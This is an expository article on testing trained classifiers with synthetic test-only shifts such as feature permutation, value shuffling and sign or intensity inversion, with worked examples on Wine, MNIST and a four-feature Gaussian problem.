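# Testing classifiers on synthetically shifted tabular and image data

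## What it means to test a trained classifier on shifted data

A classifier is a program that sorts examples into a fixed list of classes. It might sort tumours into benign and malignant, or images of handwritten digits into the numerals 0 to 9. Its inputs are features, the numbers that describe an example, such as the alcohol content of a wine or the brightness of one pixel. To build a classifier, a researcher collects examples whose correct class, or label, is known, and splits them in two. A learning algorithm fits the classifier to the larger part, the training set. The researcher holds back the smaller part, the test set, to measure the classifier's accuracy, which is the share of test examples whose label it predicts correctly.

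This figure is a fair estimate of later performance if the training examples, test examples and later cases are all independent draws from one probability distribution. A random split ensures this for the test set but not for the later cases. Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained six image networks to classify the gender of faces, using only photographs of people with black or blond hair. Accuracy averaged 97.85% on further photographs of that kind and 87.81% on people with brown or grey hair, so the ordinary test set overestimated accuracy on the second group by about ten points.

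Small datasets rarely come with a second collection of shifted data, so researchers make one. They alter the test inputs with an operation they choose, keep the labels, and measure the same classifier's accuracy again. The usual operations are permuting features or values, inverting signs or brightness, adding random noise, and applying nonlinear warping. A change made only to the test inputs, after training, is called a test-only shift.

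Write x for the features of an example, y for its label and f for the trained classifier, including any preprocessing of the features. The shift is a map T that turns x into T(x). Its severity s sets how strong the alteration is: the standard deviation of added noise, for instance, or the proportion of values that change places. A set of alterations of one kind, usually one for each severity, is a shift family. Two accuracies then describe the classifier:

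- clean accuracy is the share of test examples with f(x) = y;
- shifted accuracy is the share of test examples with f(T(x)) = y.

In both lines, y is the original label. Some maps need more than a formula in x, because adding noise requires a fresh random draw for each example and shuffling values between rows requires the whole test table.

*Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (Montasser, Shao and Abbe, 2024) uses the complement of shifted accuracy, which is the probability that a classifier's prediction on T(x) differs from y. The paper notes that maps can describe a wide range of shifts, because by a theorem of Brenier, under mild conditions, for any two distributions of real-valued inputs some map T carries the first onto the second. The four usual families include very few of these maps. The paper also aims to train classifiers that do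 well under every map in a collection, whereas in a test-only shift the training takes no account of T.

### The usual datasets

Most experiments of this type use a handful of small public datasets.

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 150 | 4 flower measurements | 3 species |
| Wine | 178 | 13 chemical and colour measurements | 3 grape varieties |
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic) | 569 | 30 measurements of cell nuclei | 2 diagnoses |
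| scikit-learn digits | 1,797 | 64 pixels (8 × 8) | 10 digits |
| MNIST | 70,000 | 784 pixels (28 × 28) | 10 digits |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70,000 | 784 pixels (28 × 28) | 10 types of clothing |

These six datasets are used mostly for practical reasons. Iris, Wine, Breast Cancer Wisconsin and the small digits set come with scikit-learn, a free Python library for machine learning. A classifier trains on any of these four in seconds, so one person can test many classifiers at many shift severities in an afternoon. Accuracy on clean data is high for all six, which leaves plenty of room to measure a drop. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST share one format, so the same code runs on both, and anyone can look at the altered images.

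The features are also all numeric, which avoids a problem that often arises with real tables. Many tables store a category such as "occupation" as a group of columns, exactly one of which holds a 1. An arbitrary change can leave two 1s in the group, or none, so the row describes something impossible. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, built a testing tool, AURORA, that counts such rows as invalid and gives them less weight in its scores. The small datasets make accuracy measurements imprecise. A fifth of Wine is 36 rows, so a single row changes accuracy by almost three percentage points.

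### From split to score

Take Wine as the case. The researcher first splits the 178 rows at random, say 142 for training and 36 for testing. Preprocessing comes next, and for most classifiers this means standardisation. For each feature, the researcher computes the mean m and the standard deviation d over the training rows, and replaces every value x by

z = (x − m) / d.

After standardization, each feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training set. This matters for the Wine dataset because its proline column (an amino acid) runs from a few hundred to well over a thousand, while its hue column stays near 1. Without standardization, hue would have almost no effect on a classifier that compares distances between rows.

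The learning algorithm then fits the classifier to the standardised training rows. After that, the classifier's fitted parameters, any settings chosen along the way, and the thirteen pairs of m and d stay fixed. The researcher then alters the 36 test rows, passes them through this fixed pipeline and compares the predictions with the original labels. The unaltered rows go through the same pipeline to give clean accuracy. Researchers often repeat the whole sequence. *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes* (2025) trained each model five times from different random starting points, then tested each trained model at severities from 0 to 0.8 without retraining.

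The mean m and standard deviation d belong to the frozen part because recomputing them on the altered test rows can cancel the shift. If the shift multiplies a feature by a positive number a and adds b, the recomputed mean is a times the old one plus b, and the recomputed standard deviation is a times the old one. The standardised values are then the same as they would have been without the shift, so the classifier would look robust even though its inputs had not changed.

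Tabular foundation models are large networks, pre-trained on many tables, that take labelled rows as part of their input for every prediction, so it is less obvious what counts as frozen. *TACTICL* (2026), a method for compressing such models, includes a robustness check that applies the same random column permutation to the labelled rows and the test rows. Because the features still line up, the check measures sensitivity to column order rather than to a test-only shift. *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts* (Perciballi, Fall and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test-only shift by making the labelled rows and the rows to classify differ. Across six datasets of gut bacteria, all three of its alterations lowered performance, even though they left the most informative bacteria unchanged.

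T can act on the raw values or on the standardised ones, and the same formula can have quite different effects in the two cases. Noise with standard deviation 0.5 on raw Wine rows is about twice the natural spread of hue and less than a five-hundredth of the spread of proline, so it heavily distorts hue and barely changes proline. Added after standardisation, the same noise is half a standard deviation for every feature. Some papers get a similar effect on raw values by scaling the noise to each feature. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) scales it by the feature's standard deviation in the split under test, so its unit of severity also depends on the test rows.

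The order of standardising and shifting can also determine whether the shift has its intended meaning. *Generalization is not a universal guarantee* (2025) includes a test on Abalone, a dataset of shellfish measurements used to predict the number of shell rings. One alteration multiplies every feature by 2 to imitate a species with larger bodies. This works on raw measurements. On standardised ones, it moves an animal from one standard deviation below average to two below, so small animals shrink while large ones grow, and the data do not represent a larger species.

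### A four-feature example

The effect of a shift can be calculated exactly in an artificial problem small enough to solve on paper. The problem has two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each example has four features. Given the class, the features are independent Gaussians with variance 1 and means 2y, y, 0 and 0. Features 3 and 4 therefore contain no information about the class.

The classifier predicts the sign of 2x₁ + x₂. No rule does better on this problem, because this one always picks the more likely class. The ratio of the positive class's density to the negative class's is exp(4x₁) for feature 1, exp(2x₂) for feature 2, and 1 for features 3 and 4. The odds in favour of y = +1 are the product of these ratios, exp(4x₁ + 2x₂), which exceeds 1 exactly when 2x₁ + x₂ is positive.

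Clean accuracy follows from the distribution of the score 2x₁ + x₂. A weighted sum of independent Gaussians is again Gaussian. In the positive class its mean is 2·2 + 1 = 5 and its variance is 2²·1 + 1²·1 = 5, so its standard deviation is √5, about 2.24. The prediction is right when the score lies above zero, and zero is 5/√5 = √5 standard deviations below the mean. The usual notation for such probabilities is Φ(t), the chance that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t: Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84.1% and Φ(2) is 97.7%. Because the bell curve is symmetric, the chance of lying above −√5 equals the chance of lying below √5. The negative class is a mirror image, so

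clean accuracy = Φ(√5) ≈ 98.7%.

The features here are in raw units. With the two classes pooled, feature 1 has standard deviation √5 and feature 2 has √2, because the distance between the class means adds to the spread. Standardising the features would change the rule to the sign of 2√5·z₁ + √2·z₂, but each example's prediction would stay the same.

### Covariate shift and a changed rule

Two parts of a distribution can differ between training and testing. These are p(x), how often each kind of input occurs, and p(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, which a classifier is trained to approximate. Under covariate shift (a covariate is a feature), only p(x) changes. Amos Storkey's opening chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela et al., eds., 2008) gives an example in which a ban on smoking in public changes how many people smoke heavily, but not the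 risk of lung cancer for a person with given habits. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) uses the term concept shift for the opposite case, where only p(y | x) changes, in problems where the features determine the label.

A test-only shift looks like covariate shift, since the researcher alters the inputs and leaves the labels alone. Montasser and his co-authors use the name in just this sense. But the frozen classifier computes its prediction from the altered numbers, and as a function of those numbers the rule has usually changed. Suppose that T is invertible, so that each altered input comes from exactly one original. An example that now sits at x′ sat at T⁻¹(x′) before, and its label went with it. Hence

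p_new(y | x′) = p_old(y | T⁻¹(x′)).

Covariate shift requires the left-hand side to equal p_old(y | x′). That happens only if T moves inputs to places where the label probabilities are the same as at the place they left. An arbitrary T has no reason to do that. (When T is random, as with noise, the right-hand side becomes an average over the originals that could have produced x′, and the conclusion is much the same.)

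In the four-feature example, the class odds exp(4x₁ + 2x₂) do not depend on feature 3, so adding 1 to that feature in every test example produces covariate shift in the strict sense, and accuracy stays at 98.7%. Adding 1 to feature 1 instead changes the class odds at a given input. Among examples with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0, about 88% belong to the positive class before the change but only about 12% after it, because the examples that now have those values originally had x₁ = −0.5. The change raises every example's score by 2, so the classifier is correct on positive examples with probability Φ(7/√5) = 99.9% and on negative examples with probability Φ(3/√5) = 91.0%, which gives an accuracy of 95.5% on the shifted data.

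This second alteration removes no information. A rule that predicts the sign of 2x₁ + x₂ − 2 would still score 98.7% on the altered examples. The frozen classifier loses about three percentage points because it applies the old rule where a different one is now correct. Fitting it better could not have prevented the loss, because it was already the best possible classifier for the training distribution.

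A synthetic shift fits Storkey's category of domain shift, in which a hidden quantity x₀ determines the label and the classifier receives only a measurement f(x₀), where f differs between training and use. His examples include changed units and changed lighting. In a synthetic shift, x₀ is the original test row, and f leaves its input unchanged during training and applies T at test time. Moreno-Torres and colleagues note that p(x) and p(y | x) may change together, but they set that case aside as rare and, when they wrote, impossible to solve. That seems right for a classifier with no information about T, though a researcher who wrote T can undo it.

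Moreno-Torres and colleagues found that published definitions of covariate shift contradict one another, and that under one of them p(y | x) changes. Their own definition of concept shift depends on the direction of causation. When the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, a change in the distribution of features within a class is enough. The label causes the features in the four-feature example, so even the harmless addition to feature 3 would count as concept shift. It is therefore safer to check whether p(y | x) still holds for the altered inputs than to rely on the name of the shift.

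The problem is less severe when a test is made by selecting data. In the hair-colour experiment, every test photograph was real, and only the choice of people differed. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) bases its whole framework on changes of this kind, in which the mix of attributes such as shape and colour varies. The process that turns attributes into images stays fixed in that framework, whereas a synthetic T interferes with that process.

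### Whether the old label is still right

Shifted accuracy counts a prediction as correct when it matches the original label. This assumes label preservation, meaning that the original label is still correct after the alteration. The justification for that assumption differs between shifts.

One argument for keeping the old labels is that the object has not changed. If T imitates a miscalibrated instrument, the altered row still describes the same wine, made from the same grape variety. The Abalone test relies on the assumption that its imaginary species has bodies twice the size but the same number of rings. This justifies scoring with the old labels, but the rule relating features to labels can still change. Adding 1 to feature 1 changed it, and that shift could also come from an instrument that reads high.

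A stronger argument for keeping the original labels is that T does not change whatever determines the label. *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations* (2022) states this as the condition g(T(x)) = g(x), where g extracts the part of the input that causes the label. Replacing the background satisfies this condition when the task is to tell horses from camels. *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy* (2021) applies the same reasoning to MNIST. Its test sets place new backgrounds behind the original digits and keep the original labels because the digits are still there.

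A person can check whether a shifted image keeps its original label by looking at it. Sometimes it does not, as when a flipped digit looks like another digit. People cannot check tabular data this way because, as Silva and colleagues observe, tabular values lack perceptual structure. Nobody can look at thirteen altered chemical measurements and confirm the grape variety. If no wine could have those measurements, the correct label is unclear. Accuracy on the shifted data then still measures how often the classifier predicts the original labels, but a low value is hard to call an error.

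### Detection and adversarial attack

Shift detection experiments also use altered test data, but to determine whether new inputs come from the training distribution. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) split MNIST into 50,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images, altered only the test set, and ran statistical tests for a difference between the validation and test inputs. They varied the strength of the alteration and the fraction of images affected, from 10% to 100%. They did not use test labels to detect the shift.

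*Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a similar experiment on Fashion-MNIST with a shift family in the strict sense. It adds Gaussian noise with variance 1/9 to all 784 pixels and raises the noise's mean in steps from 0 to 0.5. At each step, it reports how often, in 100 repetitions, a test finds a change in the distribution of an uncertainty score. This detection rate need not track accuracy. In the four-feature problem, a test with enough examples would certainly detect the 1 added to feature 3, although the classifier's accuracy does not change. Rabanser and colleagues therefore distinguish malignant shifts, which damage predictions, from benign ones.

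An adversarial attack searches for the alteration that does the most harm. AURORA, for instance, runs five attack methods against a given model and produces altered rows specific to it. In a test-only shift, the researcher fixes T in advance, independently of the classifier's predictions. Montasser and colleagues describe the difference as one of order. An adversarial evaluation picks the worst alteration for each example and then averages the errors. Their framework first averages the errors over all examples for each map, then picks the map with the highest average.

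The four-feature problem illustrates the gap between the two. The permitted alterations are adding 1 to feature 1 or subtracting 1 from it. Applying either one to every example gives a shifted accuracy of 95.5%. An attacker who can choose between them for each example subtracts 1 for the positive class and adds 1 for the negative class, which always pushes the score towards the wrong side and lowers accuracy to Φ(3/√5), or 91.0%.

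## Permutation of features, pixels and values

The effect of a permutation depends on which list it rearranges, and papers on robustness use the word for quite different operations. In *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes*, "feature permutation" replaces some values with others from the same column. In *TACTICL*, "feature order permutation" reorders whole columns.

Write the test set as a table with one row per example and one column per feature, and let X(i, j) be the value of feature j in example i. Three operations cover most uses of the word:

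- Column reordering applies one permutation σ of the columns to every example: X′(i, j) = X(i, σ(j)). Each example keeps all its values, but the classifier receives them in the wrong places.
- Value shuffling applies a separate permutation π_j of the rows to each chosen feature j: X′(i, j) = X(π_j(i), j). The column contains the same values as before, so the feature's distribution stays the same, but its link to the label and to the other features breaks.
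- Shared value shuffling applies a single permutation π of the rows to all the chosen features: X′(i, j) = X(π(i), j). The chosen features keep their links to one another and lose their links to the label and to the remaining features.

All three can happen by accident. A program may export the columns in a new order, someone may sort one column of a spreadsheet without the others, or a faulty join may attach half of a table to the wrong rows.

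### Moving features to other positions

The classifier in the four-feature example doubles the value at position 1 and adds the value at position 2. Swapping features 1 and 2 changes its score to 2x₂ + x₁. In the positive class this score has mean 2·1 + 2 = 4, and its variance is still 5, so the accuracy is Φ(4/√5) = 96.3%. The loss is small because both features tend to be higher in the positive class. If the two informative features move to positions 3 and 4, positions 1 and 2 contain only noise and the accuracy is 50%.

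Four features have 24 possible orders, counting the original one, and the accuracy depends only on what lands in the first two positions.

| Features at positions 1 and 2 | Number of orders | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 2 | 98.7% |
| 2, then 1; or 1, then an uninformative feature | 6 | 96.3% |
| 2, then an uninformative feature; or an uninformative feature, then 1 | 8 | 81.4% |
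| An uninformative feature, then 2 | 4 | 67.3% |
| Two uninformative features | 4 | 50.0% |

The mean accuracy over all 24 orders of the four features is about 79%, and no single order gives an accuracy within two percentage points of it. A randomly chosen order has a one-in-three chance of giving 96.3% or more, and the same chance of giving 67.3% or less. A single order is therefore weak evidence about the classifier. Averaging over every order is easy with four features, but the 13 features of Wine have about 6.2 billion orders, so the researcher has to sample many of them and report the spread of the results.

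Reordering the columns removes no information. After the swap, a rule that gives position 2 twice the weight of position 1 still scores 98.7%. The frozen classifier fails only because it applies its weights to the wrong features.

The result also depends on whether the reordering comes before or after standardisation. If the researcher standardises the four features and then swaps the first two, accuracy is 91.5% instead of 96.3%, because the rule's weights on those standardised features, 2√5 and √2, differ by more than a factor of two. The difference is far larger in the Wine data. A raw proline value of 750 placed in the hue column becomes roughly 3,000 when standardised with hue's mean and standard deviation. The test then measures how the classifier handles extreme values more than whether it depends on column order. Value shuffling avoids this because each value stays in its own column.

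### Permuting pixels

Pixel permutation is column reordering applied to images. The researcher draws one random order for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and rearranges every image in that order. The digits then look like static to a person. Most pixel permutation experiments rearrange the training images in the same way, so their results provide little evidence about a shift that affects only the test images.

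Applying the same pixel permutation to every MNIST image produces Permuted MNIST, a standard benchmark for continual learning, where a network learns several tasks in turn and researchers measure how much it forgets of the earlier ones. Each new permutation provides a new task, and all these tasks are equally hard for a fully connected network.

In a fully connected network, every unit of the first layer receives every pixel, each through its own weight. Write the weights as a matrix W, so that the first layer computes Wx, and write the permutation as a matrix P, so that the network receives Px instead of x. A network with the first-layer weights WPᵀ then computes

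(WPᵀ)(Px) = Wx,

because PᵀP is the identity. It gives exactly the predictions that the original network gives on the original images. Ordinary training also finds these weights as easily as the original ones. The starting weights are independent random draws from one distribution, so W and WPᵀ are equally likely starting points. Permuting the images permutes the columns of the gradient in the same way, so every training step preserves the correspondence. The network has no notion of which pixels are neighbours, and it loses nothing when they move apart.

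A convolutional network depends on how pixels are arranged. Its first layers slide small filters, often three pixels by three, across the image and compute the same weighted sum at every position. This works because neighbouring pixels form edges and strokes, and a stroke looks much the same wherever it occurs. After a permutation, the nine pixels under a filter come from unrelated parts of the digit, and there is no reason to expect a pattern at one position to recur at another.

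*Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019) compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one on MNIST, using the same pixel permutation for all training and test images. The convolutional network reached 99.5% accuracy on the original images. On permuted images it learned more slowly and was less accurate throughout training. The fully connected network, made up of only the last layers of the convolutional one, performed almost identically on both. It was more accurate than the convolutional network on permuted images at every point in training, so the extra layers reduced accuracy on those images.

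Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had used the same operation to study memorisation in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2016). They permuted the pixels of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and found that convolutional networks could still fit the training set perfectly. This was true even when every image had its own permutation, which leaves no consistent spatial pattern to learn. A perfect fit to the training data therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything about shapes.

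When only the test images change, neither kind of network can adapt. A weight that the fully connected network learned for the centre of the image may now multiply a value from a corner. The convolutional network's filters learned to detect strokes, but they now receive scattered pixels.

Averaging over all possible pixel orders shows which information survives permutation. A random order makes every arrangement of an image's pixel values equally likely, so the classifier's average response to the image depends only on which values it contains, not on where they were. Cues such as total brightness survive, and they carry some information about the digit, since a handwritten 1 usually has less ink than a 0. But the network learned to use the position of the ink and probably relies little on the total, so its average accuracy should be close to the 10% expected from guessing. A single permutation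 can give a slightly higher or lower accuracy by chance. If the network assigns nearly all the scrambled images to one digit, its accuracy is close to that digit's share of the MNIST test set, which ranges from 8.9% for fives to 11.4% for ones.

*TACTICL* applies the same column permutation to the labelled rows and the test rows, so its column-order check resembles permuted MNIST. The compressed models' performance stayed stable, which is good evidence that they do not depend on a particular column order. A conventional network distilled for the same task would need retraining after such a change. The result gives no reason to expect stability if only the test rows had their columns reordered.

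### Exchanging values between examples

Value shuffling leaves every feature in its own column, so the classifier applies the right weight to the wrong example's value. Suppose a researcher shuffles feature 1 of the four-feature example across a large test set. Each example receives its new value from a donor that is equally likely to belong to either class. For a positive example, the mean of the score 2x₁ + x₂ is 4 + 1 = 5 if the donor is positive and −4 + 1 = −3 if the donor is negative. The variance is 5 in both cases, so

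shifted accuracy = ½[Φ(5/√5) + Φ(−3/√5)] = ½(98.7% + 9.0%) ≈ 53.9%.

If the researcher shuffles feature 2 instead, the mean is 4 + 1 = 5 or 4 − 1 = 3, and accuracy is ½(98.7% + 91.0%) ≈ 94.9%. Shuffling feature 3 or 4 changes nothing.

Unlike column reordering, shuffling a feature's values across examples destroys information. Once feature 1 is noise, the best possible rule is the sign of x₂, which is right Φ(1) = 84.1% of the time. About 15 of the 45 percentage points that the frozen classifier loses are therefore unavoidable. It loses the other 30 because it still gives its largest weight to a value unrelated to the example. When feature 2 is shuffled instead, the unavoidable loss is one point and the avoidable loss is just under three.

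Researchers often set the severity of value shuffling by the fraction of features they shuffle. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* used fractions from 1% to 25% on four small tables to test whether a model's uncertainty rises as explanations of its predictions become unstable. The link between the two was weakest for this perturbation, which the paper attributes to shuffling disrupting the dependence between features and target. The scale is also coarse for small tables. Two of the four datasets, Rice and Ecoli, have seven features, so 25% is fewer than two columns, and the result depends heavily on the columns drawn. In the four-feature example, 25% is one column, and accuracy ranges from 53.9% to 98.7% depending on which column is shuffled, with an average of about 87%.

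The problem with keeping the old labels is especially clear when one permutation moves all the features together. Every altered row is then a genuine test row with another row's label attached, so the distribution of the inputs is unchanged. With K equally common classes, even a classifier that identifies every row correctly has an accuracy of only about 1/K against the old labels, and its errors come entirely from the scoring. The same problem occurs to a lesser degree when only some features are shuffled. After a shuffle of feature 1, a positive example with a negative donor typically has a score near −3. Under the training distribution, a row with that score almost certainly belongs to the negative class, so the test counts a sensible prediction as an error.

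### Why checks on single columns miss a shuffle

Shuffling is also hard to detect. In *Feature Shift Localization Network* (2025), Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues trained a neural network, FSL-Net, to identify which features differ between two datasets. To test it, they split each of several datasets in half, scaled the features to lie between 0 and 1, and altered 5%, 10% or 25% of the features in one half. They took the alterations from their group's 2023 paper on an earlier method, DataFix.

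| Label | Change to the chosen features | Distribution of each feature |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Random numbers between 0 and 1 replace the values | Changes |
| E2 | x becomes 1 − x | Changes |
| E3 | Value shuffling, with a separate permutation for each feature | Stays the same |
| E4 | Each value moves up or down at random by 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1, within the limits 0 and 1 | Changes, with about the same mean |
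| E5 | Values round to 0 or 1 | Changes |
| E6 | Categories flip with probability 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 | Changes |
| E7 | Values pass through a small neural network | Changes |
| E8 | Value shuffling, with one shared permutation | Stays the same |
| E9 | Predictions from similar examples replace continuous values | Not specified |
| E10 | Predictions from similar examples replace categories | Not specified |

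Methods that test one feature at a time, such as MRMR and Fast-CMIM, did well on changes to single-feature distributions but failed entirely on E3 and E8. FSL-Net, DataFix and several methods that test each feature conditionally on the others could find the shuffled columns. E3 permutes the chosen features separately, which makes them independent of one another, while E8 keeps their joint distribution and breaks only their link to the untouched features. When only one feature is chosen, E3 and E8 are the same operation.

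These experiments measured whether a method identified the right features, and did not use a classifier of the original labels. The four-feature example shows how much accuracy a classifier could lose if a method misses the shift. Shuffling feature 1 reduces accuracy from 98.7% to 53.9% but leaves every column's histogram unchanged, so someone who monitored only the columns' means and ranges would see nothing wrong.

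### Permutation importance and impossible examples

Value shuffling is better known as a way of explaining models. In 2001 Leo Breiman proposed it for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, as a measure of how much a model relies on each feature. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, write this permutation importance of feature j as

VI(j) = Σᵢ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ^π,j)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))],

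where L is the loss, a number for how wrong a prediction is, and xᵢ^π,j is example i after a shuffle of feature j. If L is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, dividing the sum by the number of examples gives clean accuracy minus shifted accuracy. On a test set, permutation importance is then exactly the accuracy lost under a test-only shift. In the four-feature example it is about 45 points for feature 1 and 4 for feature 2.

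The method is popular because it takes little compute, needs no tuning, works for any model and gives statistically stable results. Hooker and Mentch acknowledge these advantages but object that it produces examples that cannot occur. If a model uses both gender and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeats two further examples from earlier work, retired children and people who graduated from high school before they were born. Breast Cancer Wisconsin has the same problem, because its features include the area and the perimeter of cell nuclei. No closed outline can combine a large area with a very short perimeter, but shuffling either column can produce this combination.

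Permuting correlated features can produce examples far from the training data, where a model's predictions depend on how its learning algorithm extrapolates. Hooker and Mentch demonstrated the effect on simulated data for which they knew the correct feature ranking. The target was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 had weight 1, feature 9 had weight 1.2, and every feature was uniform between 0 and 1. Hooker and Mentch fitted random forests, small neural networks and linear models to 2,000 examples, repeated this 50 times, and ranked the features by permutation importance. When all features were independent, the three kinds of model agreed on the correct ranking. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation parameter of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked these two above features 3, 4 and 5, and often above feature 9, while the linear models still ranked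 the features correctly.

A smaller simulation shows why. The target depended only on feature 1, and feature 2 was irrelevant but closely correlated with it, so the training examples lay along the diagonal of a square. Shuffling spreads the test points over the whole square, including the two corners that have no training examples. A decision tree predicts the average target of the training examples in the same cell as the test point, so a cell that covers an empty corner must also include part of the diagonal. In some trees that part is at the low end, and in others it is at the high end. The forest's prediction therefore changes with feature 2, although the target does not, and the irrelevant feature appears important.

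Linear models avoid this distortion because they apply the same rule everywhere, including where there is no data. Hooker and Mentch prove that for a least-squares fit, the expected importance of a feature depends only on its coefficient and its spread, not on its correlation with other features. The distortion therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model, a combination they describe as very common. In a robustness test, two classifiers can agree on every row that could occur and still differ in shifted accuracy, because they make different predictions in regions with no data. Whether the higher-scoring classifier is more robust depends on whether rows from those regions ever arise.

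Their proposed remedies avoid the empty corners. One is to remove the feature, or replace it with a shuffled copy in the training data, and retrain the model. In the four-feature example, retraining without feature 1 lowers accuracy by 15 points and retraining without feature 2 lowers it by one, compared with 45 and 4 points for shuffling alone. Another remedy is conditional permutation, which exchanges values only between examples with similar values of the other features. If each new value of feature 1 comes from an example with the same value of feature 2, accuracy falls to about 78%, compared with 53.9% for an unrestricted shuffle. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* extends this approach. One of its methods maps each feature to a Gaussian distribution before the exchange and maps it back afterwards. Another restricts the exchange with knockoffs, which are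 synthetic copies of the features that preserve the correlations among them.

The unrestricted shuffle is still partly defensible because these remedies measure somewhat different things. Retraining measures what a feature adds to the data, whereas a test-only shift measures the effect on one fixed model. Conditional permutation hides reliance on duplicated information. If two columns are identical, swapping values in one column only between rows that match in the other changes nothing, so both columns appear unimportant even if the model uses them heavily. Conditional permutation also requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another, which is difficult to obtain from the 36 test rows of Wine.

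For robustness testing, the better reply is that real faults can also create impossible rows. The objection is strong if the shuffle represents a new population of patients, since no population contains nuclei with impossible shapes, but much weaker if it represents a corrupted file. When someone sorts only the area column of a spreadsheet, the file pairs large areas with short perimeters, and a classifier that reads it must still classify those rows.

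## Sign inversion and intensity inversion

An inversion keeps every value in its row and column but reflects it, so that high values become low and low values become high. Sign inversion replaces a standardised feature z by −z, and intensity inversion replaces a value x between 0 and 1 by 1 − x. Because z = (x − m) / d, sign inversion is equivalent to replacing x by 2m − x, which reflects x about the training mean m. Intensity inversion reflects x about 0.5, so the two agree only for a feature whose mean is 0.5.

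Sign inversion and intensity inversion differ greatly on MNIST because most of each image is black background. *Generalization is not a universal guarantee*, which inverts both MNIST pixels and Abalone measurements, gives a mean of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081 for the pixels. Some experiments use a third operation, which changes the sign of the raw pixels without standardising them.

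| Pixel | Original value | Sign inversion (0.261 − x) | Intensity inversion (1 − x) | Raw sign change (−x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.261 | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | −0.239 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| White | 1 | −0.739 | 0 | −1 |

Intensity inversion produces an ordinary photographic negative, a dark digit on a white background. Sign inversion turns the background dark grey and gives the strokes a brightness of −0.739, a value no image has. On the standardised scale, with pixel mean m and standard deviation d, intensity inversion, 1 − x, becomes −z + (1 − 2m)/d. For MNIST this is −z + 2.40, so intensity inversion is a sign inversion that also raises every pixel by 2.40 standard deviations.

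The name a paper uses is not enough to identify the operation. Barrabés and colleagues, for example, describe 1 − x as negation. Their data are rescaled, so in the original units this operation reflects a feature about the midpoint between its smallest and largest values, which can be far from its mean if the feature is skewed. The formula makes little sense on unscaled data, where a proline value of 750 would become −749.

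### How accuracy reverses

A two-class linear classifier without an intercept predicts the class from the sign of w·z, the weighted sum of the features. Sign inversion changes this sum to w·(−z) = −(w·z), which reverses every prediction, so an accuracy of a becomes 1 − a.

Most trained classifiers also have an intercept b, a constant added to the sum. Inversion then changes the score from w·z + b to −w·z + b, and the prediction stays the same whenever w·z is smaller than b in absolute value. With three or more classes, a linear classifier computes one score per class and picks the highest. Without intercepts, inversion reverses the order of the scores, so the classifier picks the class it previously ranked last. A good digit classifier rarely ranks the correct digit last, so its accuracy falls almost to zero after inversion.

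In the four-feature example, all the pooled means are zero, so sign inversion replaces x by −x. Inverting all four features lowers accuracy from 98.7% to 1.3%. Inverting only feature 1 changes the score to −2x₁ + x₂, whose mean in the positive class is −4 + 1 = −3, and accuracy falls to Φ(−3/√5) = 9.0%. Inverting only feature 2 gives a mean of 4 − 1 = 3 and an accuracy of 91.0%. Inverting feature 3 or 4 does not change accuracy. The result depends so much on which feature is inverted that inverting one can reverse the ranking of two classifiers.

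Applying 1 − x to the same data changes the score to 3 − (2x₁ + x₂), and the added 3 pushes predictions towards the positive class. The classifier is right on 18.6% of positive examples and almost no negative ones, or 9.3% overall. It looks more robust than under sign inversion only because 1 − x reflects the data around 0.5 instead of around its centre.

Shuffling feature 1 gave 53.9% accuracy, halfway between the clean accuracy and the 9.0% from inverting it. In a shuffle, half of the examples receive a value from the opposite class. The two classes' values are mirror images in this problem, so the shuffle acts like an inversion for those examples.

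### What below-chance accuracy means

A classifier that had lost all information about the label would score about 50% on two equally common classes. One that scores 1.3% distinguishes the classes as well as one that scores 98.7%, because reversing its predictions would raise its score to 98.7%. The frozen classifier still picks up the signal but gives it the wrong sign. On a small test set, a score slightly below 50% can be luck. Random guessing on 114 rows, a fifth of the Breast Cancer Wisconsin dataset, gives scores with a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points, so 45% could easily be luck, but 9% could hardly occur by chance.

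A low score is less informative with ten classes than with two. If a classifier never predicts the correct digit, each prediction rules out only one digit, and a random guess among the other nine is right 11% of the time. To learn more, the researcher has to look at which wrong digits the classifier predicts.

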